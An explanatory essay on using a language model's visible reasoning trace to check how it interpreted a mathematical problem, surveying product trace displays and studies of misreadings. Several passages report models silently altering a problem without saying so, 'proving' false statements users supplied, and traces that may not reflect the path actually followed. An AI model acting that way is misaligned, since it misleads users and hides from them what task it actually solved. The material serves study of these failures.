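# Checking from its visible reasoning whether a language model has understood a mathematical problem as intended

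## What the check is and what it assumes

Many current language models write out reasoning before they answer, and some products let the user read it. For a mathematical question, the user can then check how the model interpreted the problem, which the answer alone may not reveal. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a January message to the System Safety mailing list, Derek Jones (2026) gave this as his main reason for taking mathematical problems to DeepSeek and Kimi, two Chinese families of models. Both provide their chain of thought, so he can see how they have interpreted his question ("not always how I intended") and what simplifications they make ("not always applicable"). He wrote that ChatGPT and Grok often just gave an answer, although ChatGPT was starting to show more.

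The preference came at the end of a complaint about machine-written proofs. Language models now write proofs for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Jones's example of a "particularly insidious" bug is a model rewriting the original question into something easier to prove without proving that the two are equivalent. Sometimes they aren't, and Lean then correctly accepts a proof that doesn't answer the user's original question.

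A month later, in the same thread, Paul Sherwood (2026) linked a paper on reasoning models by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and asked Jones whether he was confident that the chain of thought "actually aligns with the path the model has followed". Jones replied that he had seen a model write "1+1=1" and then carry on as if the answer were 2. He thought a chain of thought was really a tree whose branches the output does not always mark, so the model may have ended the "1+1=1" branch there and followed a "1+1=2" branch without reporting it. He compared following a chain of thought to following an argument on a whiteboard, which jumps from one part of the board to another, though he said it sometimes does look like a derivation in a book. He admitted that he had "not paid particular attention" to the matter. He described the Anthropic paper as one of those about AI with evil intent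 hiding details, from a team whose jobs depend on believing that language models are more than sophisticated token predictors.

That last remark concerns the authors' motives and doesn't answer Sherwood's question. The tree is a better answer, since it explains how a plain error can appear in the text before a sound result. But it helps Jones less than he seems to think, because if branches can end without any sign in the text, a user who finds an interpretation of the question there cannot be sure that the model kept it.

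### Traces, trace summaries and worked solutions

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before answering. The text it writes before the answer is called the trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI says that it trains its GPT-5 models to reason with reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that turn out well. According to OpenAI, the models learn through this training to try different strategies and to recognise their mistakes.

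The model writes its answer as a continuation of its reasoning trace, so the answer is based partly on that trace. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, describes Claude as restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail, then drawing on all of this for the final answer. The check is possible because the model restates the question in the trace.

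Suppose a user asks how many ways five balls can go into three boxes, meaning that the balls are all different, the boxes are all different and no box is empty. The answer is 150. A model that lets boxes stay empty will get 3⁵ = 243, and one that also treats the balls as identical will get 21. Each number is the correct answer to a different problem, and the user can't tell from 243 alone which problem the model solved. But the trace may contain a line such as "each ball has three choices", which shows that the model allowed empty boxes.

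The trace is unedited and contains false starts and abandoned lines of reasoning. A trace summary is a shortened or rewritten version that the developer shows instead of the trace. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. A worked solution is the explanation in the final answer, which the model writes for the user after the trace. It normally gives a single route to the result and leaves out the false starts.

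Anthropic's documentation includes a sample that shows a summary beside a worked solution for finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary goes through the Euclidean algorithm in a few terse lines and arrives at 21, while the worked solution names the algorithm and explains that it works by repeated division. This difference hardly matters for a question with only one sensible reading, but it might for the boxes problem. A worked solution to that problem may well include the words "boxes may be empty", and a user who finds them there doesn't need the trace. The solution is less likely to show that the model considered two readings and settled on one, and a summary could also leave this out. Anthropic says that summarisation preserves the key ideas of the reasoning, but an assumption that takes up half a line of a long trace may not count as a key idea.

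### What the main products show in late 2026

Which of these texts a user can read depends on the product, and developers often change what they show. The description below is based on their own documentation as it stood between June and early December 2026.

Anthropic does not give out the raw trace of a Claude model under any display setting. Developers who use the programming interface (API) can ask for a summary, but the newer models return an empty field by default. In the Claude app, a user can open a section headed "Thinking" above the answer. Anthropic recommends this section in *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* for verifying how Claude reached its conclusion. This text is also a summary, and it can break off partway if the company's safety systems flag something in the reasoning. Users also can't count on getting the trace by asking the model to write its internal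 reasoning into the answer, because several recent Claude models may refuse this request.

SpaceXSI similarly provides summaries of Grok 4.7's reasoning and returns the reasoning itself only in encrypted form, according to *Reasoning*, company documentation last updated on 23 November. In the documentation's example, a user asks for the impact speed of a projectile launched at 30 m/s, 37° above the horizontal, from a 45 m cliff. The summary first repeats the problem word for word, which doesn't show how the model interpreted it. It then sets the height of the ground to zero, applies conservation of energy and gets about 42.4 m/s. It never mentions air resistance. Almost any physics teacher would also leave that out, but a user who wanted it included would have to infer from the method that the model had ignored it.

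According to Google's September documentation, the Gemini API also outputs only summaries, and only when the developer requests them. Google advises users who get an unexpected response to analyse the summaries carefully and see how the model broke down the task, which is close to Jones's own use. But Google Cloud, in *Thinking*, tells users of Agent Studio, a tool on its enterprise platform, that they can view the "full thinking process".

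The evidence for OpenAI is older. According to *Reasoning models*, documentation from June that recommends GPT-5.5 for most work, OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning tokens and provides a summary only to developers who opt in. Vercel, whose gateway gives developers access to other companies' models, lists reasoning summaries among the options for the later GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that little has changed.

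The two products that Jones prefers still show more of their reasoning. According to *Thinking Mode*, its documentation from August, DeepSeek returns the chain of thought in a field next to the final answer, with thinking on by default. *Thinking Models*, Moonshot AI's documentation from July, describes the same kind of field for the Kimi models, but says only that reasoning "may be returned" for the flagship, Kimi K3. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, also produce a raw chain of thought that the person running them can read. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI adds that its hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

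Whether users see raw traces or summaries has varied over time. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, Willison observed in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that ChatGPT showed a summary of the steps and withheld the raw tokens. DeepSeek's R1 then showed its reasoning to all users. In *DeepSeek is also a design story*, a January 2025 column, Platformer counted this display among the reasons for the model's success. The columnist wrote that DeepSeek responds to a query "by telling you what it thinks you want", and compared it to an assistant who sets out a complete understanding of the request, and a plan for it, before starting work. The columnist also suggested that other companies might follow.

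For a while, developers showed more of their models' reasoning. *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, in eWeek, reports that OpenAI began to show more of o3-mini's reasoning after R1 appeared, though still as a summary. Anthropic first made Claude's thought process visible "in raw form", giving as one reason that this makes answers easier to understand and check, but has since moved to summaries. Google replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries in AI Studio, its site for trying out models, and users objected in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*. A reply there, apparently from the developers, called the summary "purely cosmetic" because it comes after the fact and doesn't affect how well the model performs. That may be true, but the summary still matters a good deal to a user who wants to check how the model read a problem, because it is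 the only part of the reasoning the user can see.

In January 2026, Jones contrasted models that show their reasoning with models that just answer. That contrast has shifted somewhat, because users of the large American products can now often read something, though usually a rewritten account of the trace.

### Taking up the right problem and solving it

A model can answer wrongly because it worked on a different problem from the one intended, or because it failed to solve the intended problem. The answer of 243 in the boxes example is the first kind of error. The arithmetic is correct, but the model allowed empty boxes, which the user meant to exclude. A model that excluded empty boxes but subtracted incorrectly would make the second kind of error.

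The usual ways of checking mathematics test only whether the model correctly solved the problem it attempted. Repeating the calculation will confirm that 3⁵ is 243. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement is what the user meant. Jones's rewritten theorem is the extreme case, because there is no real doubt about the solution, yet it solves the wrong problem.

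A correct final answer does not show that the model understood the problem as intended either. As stated in the summary of the Grok sample, the speed on impact does not depend on the launch angle. A model that misread the launch as 37° *below* the horizontal would therefore also get 42.4 m/s, and the user would find nothing wrong. If the user had then asked how far from the cliff the projectile lands, the same misreading would have led to a wrong answer.

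A user reads the trace for the model's interpretation to find out which problem the model took up. They may also find a slip in the algebra, but checking the algebra is a different task and needs more skill. To check the interpretation, a user need not be able to produce the solution or even follow it. Someone who could never derive the 150 can still read the words "boxes may be empty" and recognise that this is not what they meant. This is much of the check's appeal, since people tend to ask for formulas they cannot easily derive themselves.

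### The check as an argument

A user who reads the trace, finds nothing amiss and concludes that the model took up the intended problem is relying on four premises.

1. The model writes its reading down. This can fail because a model may build an assumption into its method without ever putting it into words, as with air resistance in the Grok sample.
2. The written reading is the one the model uses. This can fail because a model may drop a branch without notice, as Jones describes, or reach its answer by a route that the trace leaves out, which is what experiments on faithfulness (the degree to which a trace reflects what actually determined the answer) try to detect.
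3. The user notices when the written reading differs from the intended problem. This can fail because a trace may run to tens of thousands of tokens, by OpenAI's figures, while the decisive assumption takes up a few words, and human readers miss things.
4. The user knows what they intended. This can fail because someone who asks about balls and boxes may never have decided whether an empty box is allowed.

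Sherwood's question concerns the second premise. The third and fourth are about the user, and Jones assumes both when he writes that he can see how the models have interpreted him. That is reasonable for an experienced engineer asking his own questions, but less safe for a student who has copied a problem from a sheet and is unsure of its conventions. The trace can still help the student, because it may reveal a choice they did not know they had to make. But they then have to find out from another source which option the problem's author intended.

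A summary of the trace may omit the model's interpretation of the problem, or word it so generally that it fits two different problems, even if the model wrote that interpretation down and used it faithfully. A user who finds no misreading in a summary has therefore learned less than one who finds none in the full trace.

A user who finds a misreading has better grounds for their conclusion than one who finds none. They no longer need the third premise, because they have already noticed the misreading, and they need little of the first. They still have to assume that the model kept to the reading they found and that they are right about their own intention. A mistake here also does little harm. The user can add the missing condition to the question ("no box may be empty") and ask again, which takes only an extra minute or two if the model had it right all along. Mistaken reassurance does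 more harm, because the user leaves with a formula for the wrong problem and no reason to look at it again. Jones's message mentions the interpretations he caught, but he can't tell from the traces alone how many he missed.

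## How models misread problems, and how often

A misreading is any reading of a problem that differs from the one the user intended. It can be a plain mistake by the model or a reading that the user's wording allows. In the boxes problem, a model that allows empty boxes has misread the user, even though the words "five balls into three boxes" do not rule them out.

### Kinds of misreading

The simplest kind of misreading is ignoring a condition. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a benchmark of problems from secondary school to early university level. A friend owns at least 200 eggs, and one egg is left over whether the friend packs them in boxes of 12 or in boxes of 13. What is the smallest number of eggs the friend could have? Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, released in 2024, took the least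 common multiple of 12 and 13, which is 156, added one and answered 157. But 157 is less than 200, so the right answer is the next number that fits, 313.

A model can also add a condition. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn a description of a planning problem into code for an optimisation program. In one problem, the text implies but does not state that unmet demand can carry over to later periods. The model wrote the standard stock equations, in which stock never falls below zero, and so ruled out the backlog. Adding a condition is not always wrong, however. In another problem, the paper's system required the number of trucks to be a whole number. An automatic comparison marked this as a mismatch because the benchmark's reference solution has no such condition, but the stricter version is a sensible reading of a problem about trucks.

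Sometimes a model uses a condition but misinterprets it. Zhou and colleagues report a problem with a total investment of 200,000 yuan, which their system treated as an upper limit. The best plan happened to spend the whole amount, so the answer was correct and checking it did not reveal the misreading.

A model may answer a different question from the one the user asked. In one MATH problem, a car drives 120 miles at 60 miles per hour and returns by the same road, averaging 45 miles per hour over the round trip. The task is to find the speed on the way back. The whole trip takes 5 hours 20 minutes, so the return takes 3 hours 20 minutes and the speed is 36 miles per hour. A model that stopped at 3 hours 20 minutes would have understood every condition but given the return time instead of the speed.

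Choosing the wrong convention is harder to spot, because the model may use a technical term in a standard sense. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) mention "convolution" as a term whose meanings their system confused. The additive convolution of two functions f and g at n is the sum of f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n. The Dirichlet convolution is the same sum over all pairs with ab = n. If both functions always equal 1, n is 6 and only positive whole numbers count, the first gives 5 and the second gives 4. A user who writes only "the convolution of f and g" may not realise that it could mean either.

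Finally, a model may correct a false premise without saying so. If a user asks for a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is odd, the model may instead prove that the sum is even.

These kinds overlap. For instance, treating a total as an upper limit could count either as misinterpreting the budget condition or as ignoring the requirement to spend all the money.

### Model errors and ambiguous wording

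The condition "at least 200" in the egg problem is unambiguous, and the model ignored it. But a careful person could also have misread the boxes problem.

The two are not always easy to separate. In *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*, Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 250 school word problems in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects, and analysed errors on the Emirati and Jordanian versions by hand. The most frequent errors were in setting up the problem, such as misinterpreting a percentage or a comparison like "double". But some answers marked wrong followed from an alternative, internally consistent reading, and Abo Mokh and colleagues suggest that those problems may have been ambiguously worded.

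Professional translators also misread some of these problems when translating them from English into Arabic. Native speakers reviewed the translations, and their correction rates ranged from 4.0% for Saudi Arabic to 49.6% for Modern Standard Arabic, mostly because the translators had misinterpreted English expressions for mathematical relationships. Translating a problem is a different task from solving it, so these rates aren't a fair comparison with the models, but they do suggest that short school problems are easier to misread than they look.

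If the model ignored a clearly stated condition, asking again or pointing out the condition may be enough. If the wording allowed both readings, the user has to rewrite the question, because nothing in the text favours the intended reading and a second attempt may well go wrong in the same way.

### Gemini and the 700 Erdős problems

The most informative count of misreadings comes from research mathematics. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, has collected on a website. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia is an AI research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. It includes a verifier that checks solutions written in ordinary mathematical language.

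The verifier passed 212 of the 700 responses as potentially correct, and human mathematicians then graded these. They could not give a clear verdict on 12, for example because the question was open-ended. The grades for the other 200 were as follows.

| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for a problem Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
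| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79%) solved the wrong problem. Many of the 50 were trivial, because the system had read the problem as a much easier one than Erdős had in mind. The other 13 solved the intended problems, but nine of those problems turned out to have solutions in the existing literature, and Feng and colleagues judged that none of the remaining four answers would make a research paper on its own.

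According to Feng and colleagues, the 50 most often missed the intended meaning because of conventions. Bloom's site sets out its definitions, but nobody had given these to Aletheia, which commonly used another valid meaning of a technical term. Besides the two kinds of convolution, they mention strong and weak completeness, two versions of a property of number sequences. In other cases, the written problem was too easy because the website, or Erdős himself, had miscopied a statement or left something out. Feng and colleagues do not say how many of the 50 belong to each group.

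On this account, most of the 50 were reasonable readings of what Gemini had been given, so it would be unfair to call them all blunders. They were still useless to anyone who wanted the Erdős problem solved. The last step of the project was the longest and most arduous, because the team had to check whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem.

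The count has some weaknesses. Most of the first graders were not experts in the relevant areas, and the team prioritized speed, which may have made the judgments noisier. Even careful graders disagreed. Four of five mathematicians accepted the original solution to one problem and the fifth rejected it, and internal debate did not settle the matter. The figures also don't show how the system read the 137 problems with flawed answers. Some of those answers may have combined a misreading with bad mathematics, in which case there were more than 50 misreadings among the 200.

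The 79% needs careful interpretation because it comes from open problems. Nobody is known to have solved the intended version of an open problem, and it may well be hard, so a misreading that makes the problem easy is far more likely to lead to a correct proof. Suppose, for illustration, that Aletheia misread 70 of the 700 problems and solved 50 of those, but solved only 13 of the 630 it read as intended. It would have misread 10% of the problems, yet 79% of its correct solutions would be to the wrong problem. There is no reason to expect a proportion anywhere near that high for a routine formula, where the model can usually solve the intended problem too.

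### Erdős-75, a problem that Erdős himself misstated

One case, Problem 75 on Bloom's site, was difficult even for the experts. It concerns infinite graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by lines. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that no two joined vertices match. An independent set is a set of vertices with no two joined. The question is whether some graph has chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but also has large independent sets in all its large finite parts. More exactly, for every ε > 0, every part with n vertices must contain an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) vertices once n is large enough.

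Aletheia answered yes and gave a correct proof. It used a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020, which provides graphs of chromatic number ℵ₁ whose finite parts need many colours only if they are very large. Aletheia chose a graph in which any finite part that needs k colours, for k of at least 3, has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) vertices. A part with n vertices therefore needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. Vertices of the same colour form an independent set, and the largest of these sets has at least n/(log₂ log₂ n + 3) vertices. This exceeds n^(1−ε) for large n because the double logarithm grows so slowly.

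Feng and colleagues then consulted outside experts and learned that Erdős had intended a different problem, in which the graph also has exactly ℵ₁ vertices. A graph of chromatic number ℵ₁ needs at least that many, but the statement on Bloom's site allowed more. The site had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out the condition on the number of vertices. He had stated the problem correctly in two other papers.

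The missing condition matters. Another internal model solved a stronger version of the question, in which the independent set must contain at least a fixed fraction of the n vertices. The proof worked, with a fraction of one quarter, after the team repaired one step by assuming the continuum hypothesis. But the graph it builds has 2^ℵ₁ vertices, which is always more than ℵ₁, so the proof answers the question as written but does not meet the condition that Erdős meant to include.

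Reading the trace probably could not have helped here. The system took the problem exactly as the website stated it, so anyone comparing the trace with the website would have found that they agreed. The website's wording did not match the author's intention, and only people who knew how Erdős had posed the problem elsewhere could find the mismatch.

### Counts from other studies

For more ordinary mathematics, the most detailed figures come from Yoshida and colleagues. They ran Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set, excluded responses that broke off before an answer, and classified by hand the errors in 583 wrong answers. They counted 185 errors in understanding the problem:

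- 69 misreadings of figures, tables, charts and graphs
- 53 ignored conditions
- 31 added conditions
- 27 misinterpreted conditions
- 5 misinterpretations of a range, quantity or comparison

Yoshida and colleagues also found 230 errors of logic and 135 of arithmetic or algebra. Because an answer could contain several kinds of error, the 185 misreadings affected at most 185 of the 583 wrong answers, or about 32%. Without the figures and tables, the maximum is 116, or about 20%. The line between misreadings and errors of logic is also somewhat arbitrary. For example, they counted 12 cases as errors of logic even though the model had mishandled the stated conditions and so chosen an unsuitable method.

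They also tried to prevent such errors with a longer prompt that told the model, among other things, to check whether it had extracted all the conditions and whether it had introduced any that the problem did not state. With this prompt the model got the egg problem right. On 4,300 test problems, the average number of wrong answers fell from 1,111 to 1,079 for Llama, from 692 to 443 for Qwen3-32B and from 2,058 to 2,022 for Gemma 2 27B. It isn't clear how many misreadings the prompt prevented, because it also covered errors of logic and nobody classified the errors that remained.

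Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, report a much smaller count, for a much stronger model. Their system uses GPT-5.5-Pro both to write proofs and to criticise them. They collected 30 open problems from mathematicians, mostly at ETH Zurich, and sent the outputs to the people who had posed the problems. Of the 21 outputs that were reviewed, 5 were complete solutions, 2 were promising but not yet fully verified, 8 made partial progress and 4 made almost none. The other 2 were correct solutions to easier versions of the problem.

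Only two of the 21 reviewed outputs misread the problem, but no reviewer reported that an output claiming to solve the stated problem was mathematically false. As far as the reviews show, misreading was therefore the only way the system presented a finished solution that its user could not use. The misreadings occurred even though GPT-5.5-Pro had screened every problem for accuracy and completeness, and the mathematicians had helped revise the statements where necessary. The critic did not prevent them either, because it shares the author's reading of the problem. Schmitt and colleagues caution that three of the 30 problems produced no output because of technical failures, six outputs had not yet been reviewed, and the team kept adjusting the system between runs.

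In optimisation, Zhou and colleagues examined the 40 problems that their system, also called SemOPT, still got wrong on three benchmarks, out of a total of 171 implied by the accuracies they report. The system uses GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to write the solution and a separately trained model to score how well it matches the description. Of the 40 errors, 28 were in the mathematical formulation, 9 in the choice of overall strategy and 3 in the code. Within the formulation, 15 errors were in the constraints, 7 in the decision variables (the quantities that the program is free to choose), 4 in the objective and 2 in the parameters. Zhou and colleagues say that constraint errors are so common because descriptions often leave requirements implicit. Not all of these errors are misreadings, since a model may understand a requirement correctly and then write the wrong inequality for it.

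In an earlier test in the same paper, Zhou and colleagues had a model write solver code for one of the benchmarks without their correction system, then review its own work three times. It fixed 66.7% of the cases in which the code failed to run or the solver found no feasible solution, but only 21.4% of those in which the code ran without matching the problem. Errors of the second kind may persist because code that solves the wrong problem runs normally and returns a number, with no error message.

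### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Combining these figures into one rate, such as "models misread a fifth of problems", would be meaningless because the researchers counted different things in different sets of answers.

| Source | System | Answers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Aletheia (Gemini Deep Think) | 200 answers to open Erdős problems that passed the system's verifier and received a clear grade | 50 correct solutions to unintended problems |
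| Yoshida and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 583 wrong answers to MATH problems | 185 errors in understanding the problem |
| Schmitt and colleagues | ProofCouncil (GPT-5.5-Pro) | 21 reviewed outputs for researchers' open problems | 2 correct solutions to easier problems |
| Zhou and colleagues | SemOPT (GPT-4.1 Nano) | 40 wrong answers left after correction | 28 errors in the mathematical formulation, some of them misreadings |

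The first two rows count almost entirely different cases. Feng and colleagues counted a misreading only if the mathematics that followed was correct, while Yoshida and colleagues counted one only if the final answer was wrong. The second sample would therefore exclude a case like the 200,000 yuan budget, where the wrong reading led to the right number. Zhou and colleagues looked for such cases separately. On a set of 100 optimisation problems, their system matched the reference answer on 49, but its formulation was correct on only 47.

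The problems differ as well. Textbook authors normally try to include every condition the solver needs, whereas the Erdős problems often rely on definitions that specialists share, and some are misstated. The models range from a small, cheap one to one of the strongest publicly available in mid-2026. Nobody ran two of the systems on the same problems, so these figures cannot show whether stronger models misread less.

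None of these four studies measured how often a current model misreads an ordinary question that someone has typed in their own words, which is what a user like Jones would want to know. To measure that, researchers would need to collect such questions, ask the people who wrote them what they meant, and check how the model interpreted each one, even when its answer was correct. ProofCouncil comes closest because the people who posed the problems reviewed the results, but its problems were unsolved research questions that had already been screened.

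### False statements and silent repair

The intended problems discussed so far had sensible answers, even when their wording was faulty. Sometimes, though, a user believes something false and asks the model to prove it. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested how models respond to such requests, using problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. GPT-5-mini changed each problem into a plausible but false statement. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then revised the statements and discarded those that were meaningless or too easy to detect, leaving 504.

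In one of the original problems, contestants had to find all functions f on the integers from 10¹⁰⁰ upwards that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y), where c is a fixed positive integer. In the altered version, the model has to show that a function other than zero satisfies the equation, but no such function exists.

Petrov and colleagues used a language model to sort the responses into four groups. In the best case, the tested model disproved the statement and recovered the original theorem. Some responses detected that the statement was false but did not recover the original. Others solved the original problem without disproving the faulty one, a silent repair that Petrov and colleagues call "Corrected". In the worst case, the tested model produced a "proof" of the false statement. The sorting agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250 responses.

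GPT-5 did best of the ten models but still "proved" 29.0% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.2%, although it solved more of the original problems than most of the others. All ten models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. On problems that ask for a proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version more often when the original was too hard for it to solve (47.7% of cases) than when it could solve the original (21.5%). Earlier benchmarks, in which researchers removed necessary information from simpler problems or added contradictory conditions, also found that leading models tend to accept faulty questions. Petrov and colleagues think those benchmarks probably underestimate the tendency because their problems are so easy.

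These percentages don't measure how often models misread problems, because a model that "proves" a false statement has usually taken the statement as the user wrote it and failed to notice that it is false. The check is not designed to catch this failure. A user who looks at the model's reasoning will find their own claim there, and it will look right to them because they believe it.

Silent repair changes the reading of a problem, but it is less clear that this is a fault. Petrov and colleagues say that a model should correct the user openly. This seems right when the user wants to know whether a statement is true, because a proof of a different statement doesn't tell them that the original is false. But if the user made a typo, the repaired version is the intended problem. If Aletheia had silently restricted Erdős-75 to graphs with ℵ₁ vertices, it would have been working on the question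 Erdős meant. A model usually can't tell from the text alone which kind of user it has, so there is good reason for it to mention the change.

Prompting can make silent repair more common. Petrov and colleagues told models to check that a problem was correct before solving it. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved the most, with its rate of false proofs falling by 34.1 percentage points. Most of the gains from this prompt came from "Corrected" responses, in which the model solved the original problem without flagging the mistake. A user who adds such an instruction will probably receive fewer false proofs, but has more reason to compare the problem the model solved with the one they wrote.

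### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

A proof that Lean has checked is about as certain as mathematics gets, but Lean checks it only against a formal statement, which a person or a model has to write first. For the boxes problem, someone might write that there are exactly 243 functions from a set of five elements (the balls) to a set of three (the boxes). To exclude empty boxes, they would have to count only surjective functions, which use every box, and write 150. Both statements are true, so Lean will accept a proof of either, even if the user meant the other.

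One reason Feng and colleagues give for not relying on formal verification for the Erdős problems is that many of the statements are open-ended or easy to misinterpret, so an expert still has to decide whether a verified proof addresses the intended meaning. Their example is Erdős-75, whose statement on the website left out the number of vertices. Aletheia's proof was in ordinary language, but a faithful Lean version of the statement would have had the same omission, and Lean would have certified a correct answer to a question Erdős did not mean to ask.

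Schmitt and colleagues checked by hand the scope of a Lean proof concerning Erdős problem 539. Any set of n positive whole numbers gives a collection of quotients a/gcd(a, b), where a and b are in the set and gcd(a, b) is their greatest common divisor. The problem is to estimate h(n), the smallest number of different quotients that such a set can give. ProofCouncil found a proof that h(n) is at most n^(1/2) · exp(C√(log n)) for some constant C. Together with a lower bound, this implies that log h(n)/log n tends to 1/2 as n grows.

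OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.5, then formalised the main parts of the argument in Lean, and the researchers checked by hand that the formal version meant what it should. The Lean proof covers the limit of 1/2 but not the sharper bound. The limit is a substantially weaker result, since it would also allow h(n) to grow like n^(1/2) · exp((log n)^0.9), which eventually exceeds the sharper bound whatever the value of C. Schmitt and colleagues state plainly what the Lean proof covers, but someone who heard only that the result "has been verified in Lean" could easily believe that Lean had checked the sharper bound.

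## How a reading shows up in a trace

A model's reading of a problem is usually spread across the trace. Part of it appears in the opening lines, and the rest may show only in a choice of variables, an assumption halfway down or the method. A formal statement in Lean, by contrast, is in one place, where anyone can compare it with the original question.

### One question with four readings

Suppose a software team asks how many ways n faults can be assigned to k testers so that every tester gets at least one. The wording leaves open whether swapping two faults, or two testers, makes a different assignment, and the count depends on both.

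| Faults | Testers | Formula | Value at n = 4, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| distinct | distinct | k!·S(n,k) | 14 |
| identical | distinct | C(n−1, k−1) | 3 |
| distinct | interchangeable | S(n,k) | 7 |
| identical | interchangeable | partitions of n into k parts | 2 |

S(n,k), a Stirling number of the second kind, is the number of ways to split n distinct objects into k non-empty groups that have no names or order. The four faults can be split into two groups by setting one apart from the other three (4 ways) or by forming two pairs (3 ways), so S(4,2) is 7. If the groups go to two testers, Ann and Ben, each split gives two assignments, for a total of 14. With k testers, each split gives k! assignments.

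If the faults are identical, only how many each tester gets matters. Ann can have one, two or three of the four, so the count is 3, which is C(n−1, k−1), the number of ways to choose k−1 things from n−1. If the testers are interchangeable too, a split of one and three is the same as three and one, so the count is 2.

A manager with numbered bug reports and named colleagues means the reading in the first row of the table. Someone who only wants to know how the workload could be split might mean the second. A model could reasonably choose any of the four readings.

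### Where to look

DeepSeek-R1's traces have a fairly regular structure. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) divides each of 400 traces, a quarter of them on mathematics, into four phases. The model first defines the problem, typically ending with a sentence such as "I need to find". It then breaks the problem down and works out a first answer. Next it may reconsider, often several times, with openings such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Is there another way to interpret this?" Finally it settles on an answer. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that displays traces in these phases and divides the phases further. The first phase, for example, contains "Rephrase" and "Define Goal", and the third contains "Try Alternative" and "Abandonment".

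The opening restatement is the easiest place to start checking because it is short. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 label every sentence that 15 models wrote on 100 competition problems. Its labels matched human labels for 86% of the sentences in a test sample. In DeepSeek-R1's output, sentences that only repeated or restated the problem made up 3.5% of the tokens (about 320 of 9,250). For the other open reasoning models, the share was 2.9% to 4.2%. Most of these sentences came at the start, so a user can read them in a minute or two.

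Restatements of the problem may not show much, however. Li and colleagues excluded any that also analysed the problem, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly separates sentences that restate the question from those that make assumptions. Marjanović and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1 opens by stating only the unknown, whereas people normally state the given information too. For example, "I need to find the number of ways to assign n faults to k testers" fits all four rows of the table.

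The goal stated in a trace is worth checking separately, since a model can get every condition right and still answer a different question. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) deleted the question from complete problems, leaving one with only the statement that a bicycle was travelling at 20 feet per minute. In more than 90% of the traces where DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Plus did not ask what the user wanted, they invented a goal. A user who forgot to include the question would therefore probably find a goal in the trace that they never set.

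After the opening, the choice of variables and method often shows more than the restatement did. The lines below are typical of counting problems.

| Line in the trace | Reading it suggests |
|---|---|
| "Let xᵢ be the number of faults that tester i gets, and count the solutions of x₁ + … + xₖ = n" | Identical faults, distinct testers |
| "Each fault has k choices" | Distinct faults and testers; testers may have no faults unless a later line excludes this |
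| "Subtract the assignments that leave some tester with nothing" | Distinct faults and testers, with no tester left out |
| "Split the faults into k non-empty groups" | Distinct faults; interchangeable testers unless a factor of k! follows |
| "List the partitions of n" | Identical faults, interchangeable testers |

A single line of this kind isn't enough to tell which reading the model is using, because later steps can change what is being counted. A model that starts with the numbers xᵢ might then multiply by the number of ways to choose which faults each tester gets, which would mean it is treating the faults as distinct after all.

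Words such as "assume", "treat as" and "presumably" show where the model fills a gap. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that write code, gives "I will assume the data is sorted" as an example of a condition that a model invents instead of asking. But a search for such words will miss many assumptions, because in the most common failure *ClarEval* reports for single exchanges, the model takes the most likely meaning without saying so, for instance that "clean up" the data means deleting rows with missing values.

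Other signs suggest that the model is departing from a condition the user did state. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) lists three: the model reinterprets a straightforward condition in several ways, suggests that the question contains a typo or translation mistake, or deals with only part of the instructions. A line such as "they probably meant that testers can have no faults" would be a reason to read the trace more carefully.

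### Returns to the wording

A model may return to the problem's wording long after the trace begins. In one example from Marjanović and colleagues, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. DeepSeek-R1 writes "half that much of what?", decides that this refers to the blue fibre, and gets 3 bolts. It then rereads the phrase more than once, considers whether "half" could mean half of the total, and keeps its first reading. A user can follow this easily because both the question and the decision are in the text.

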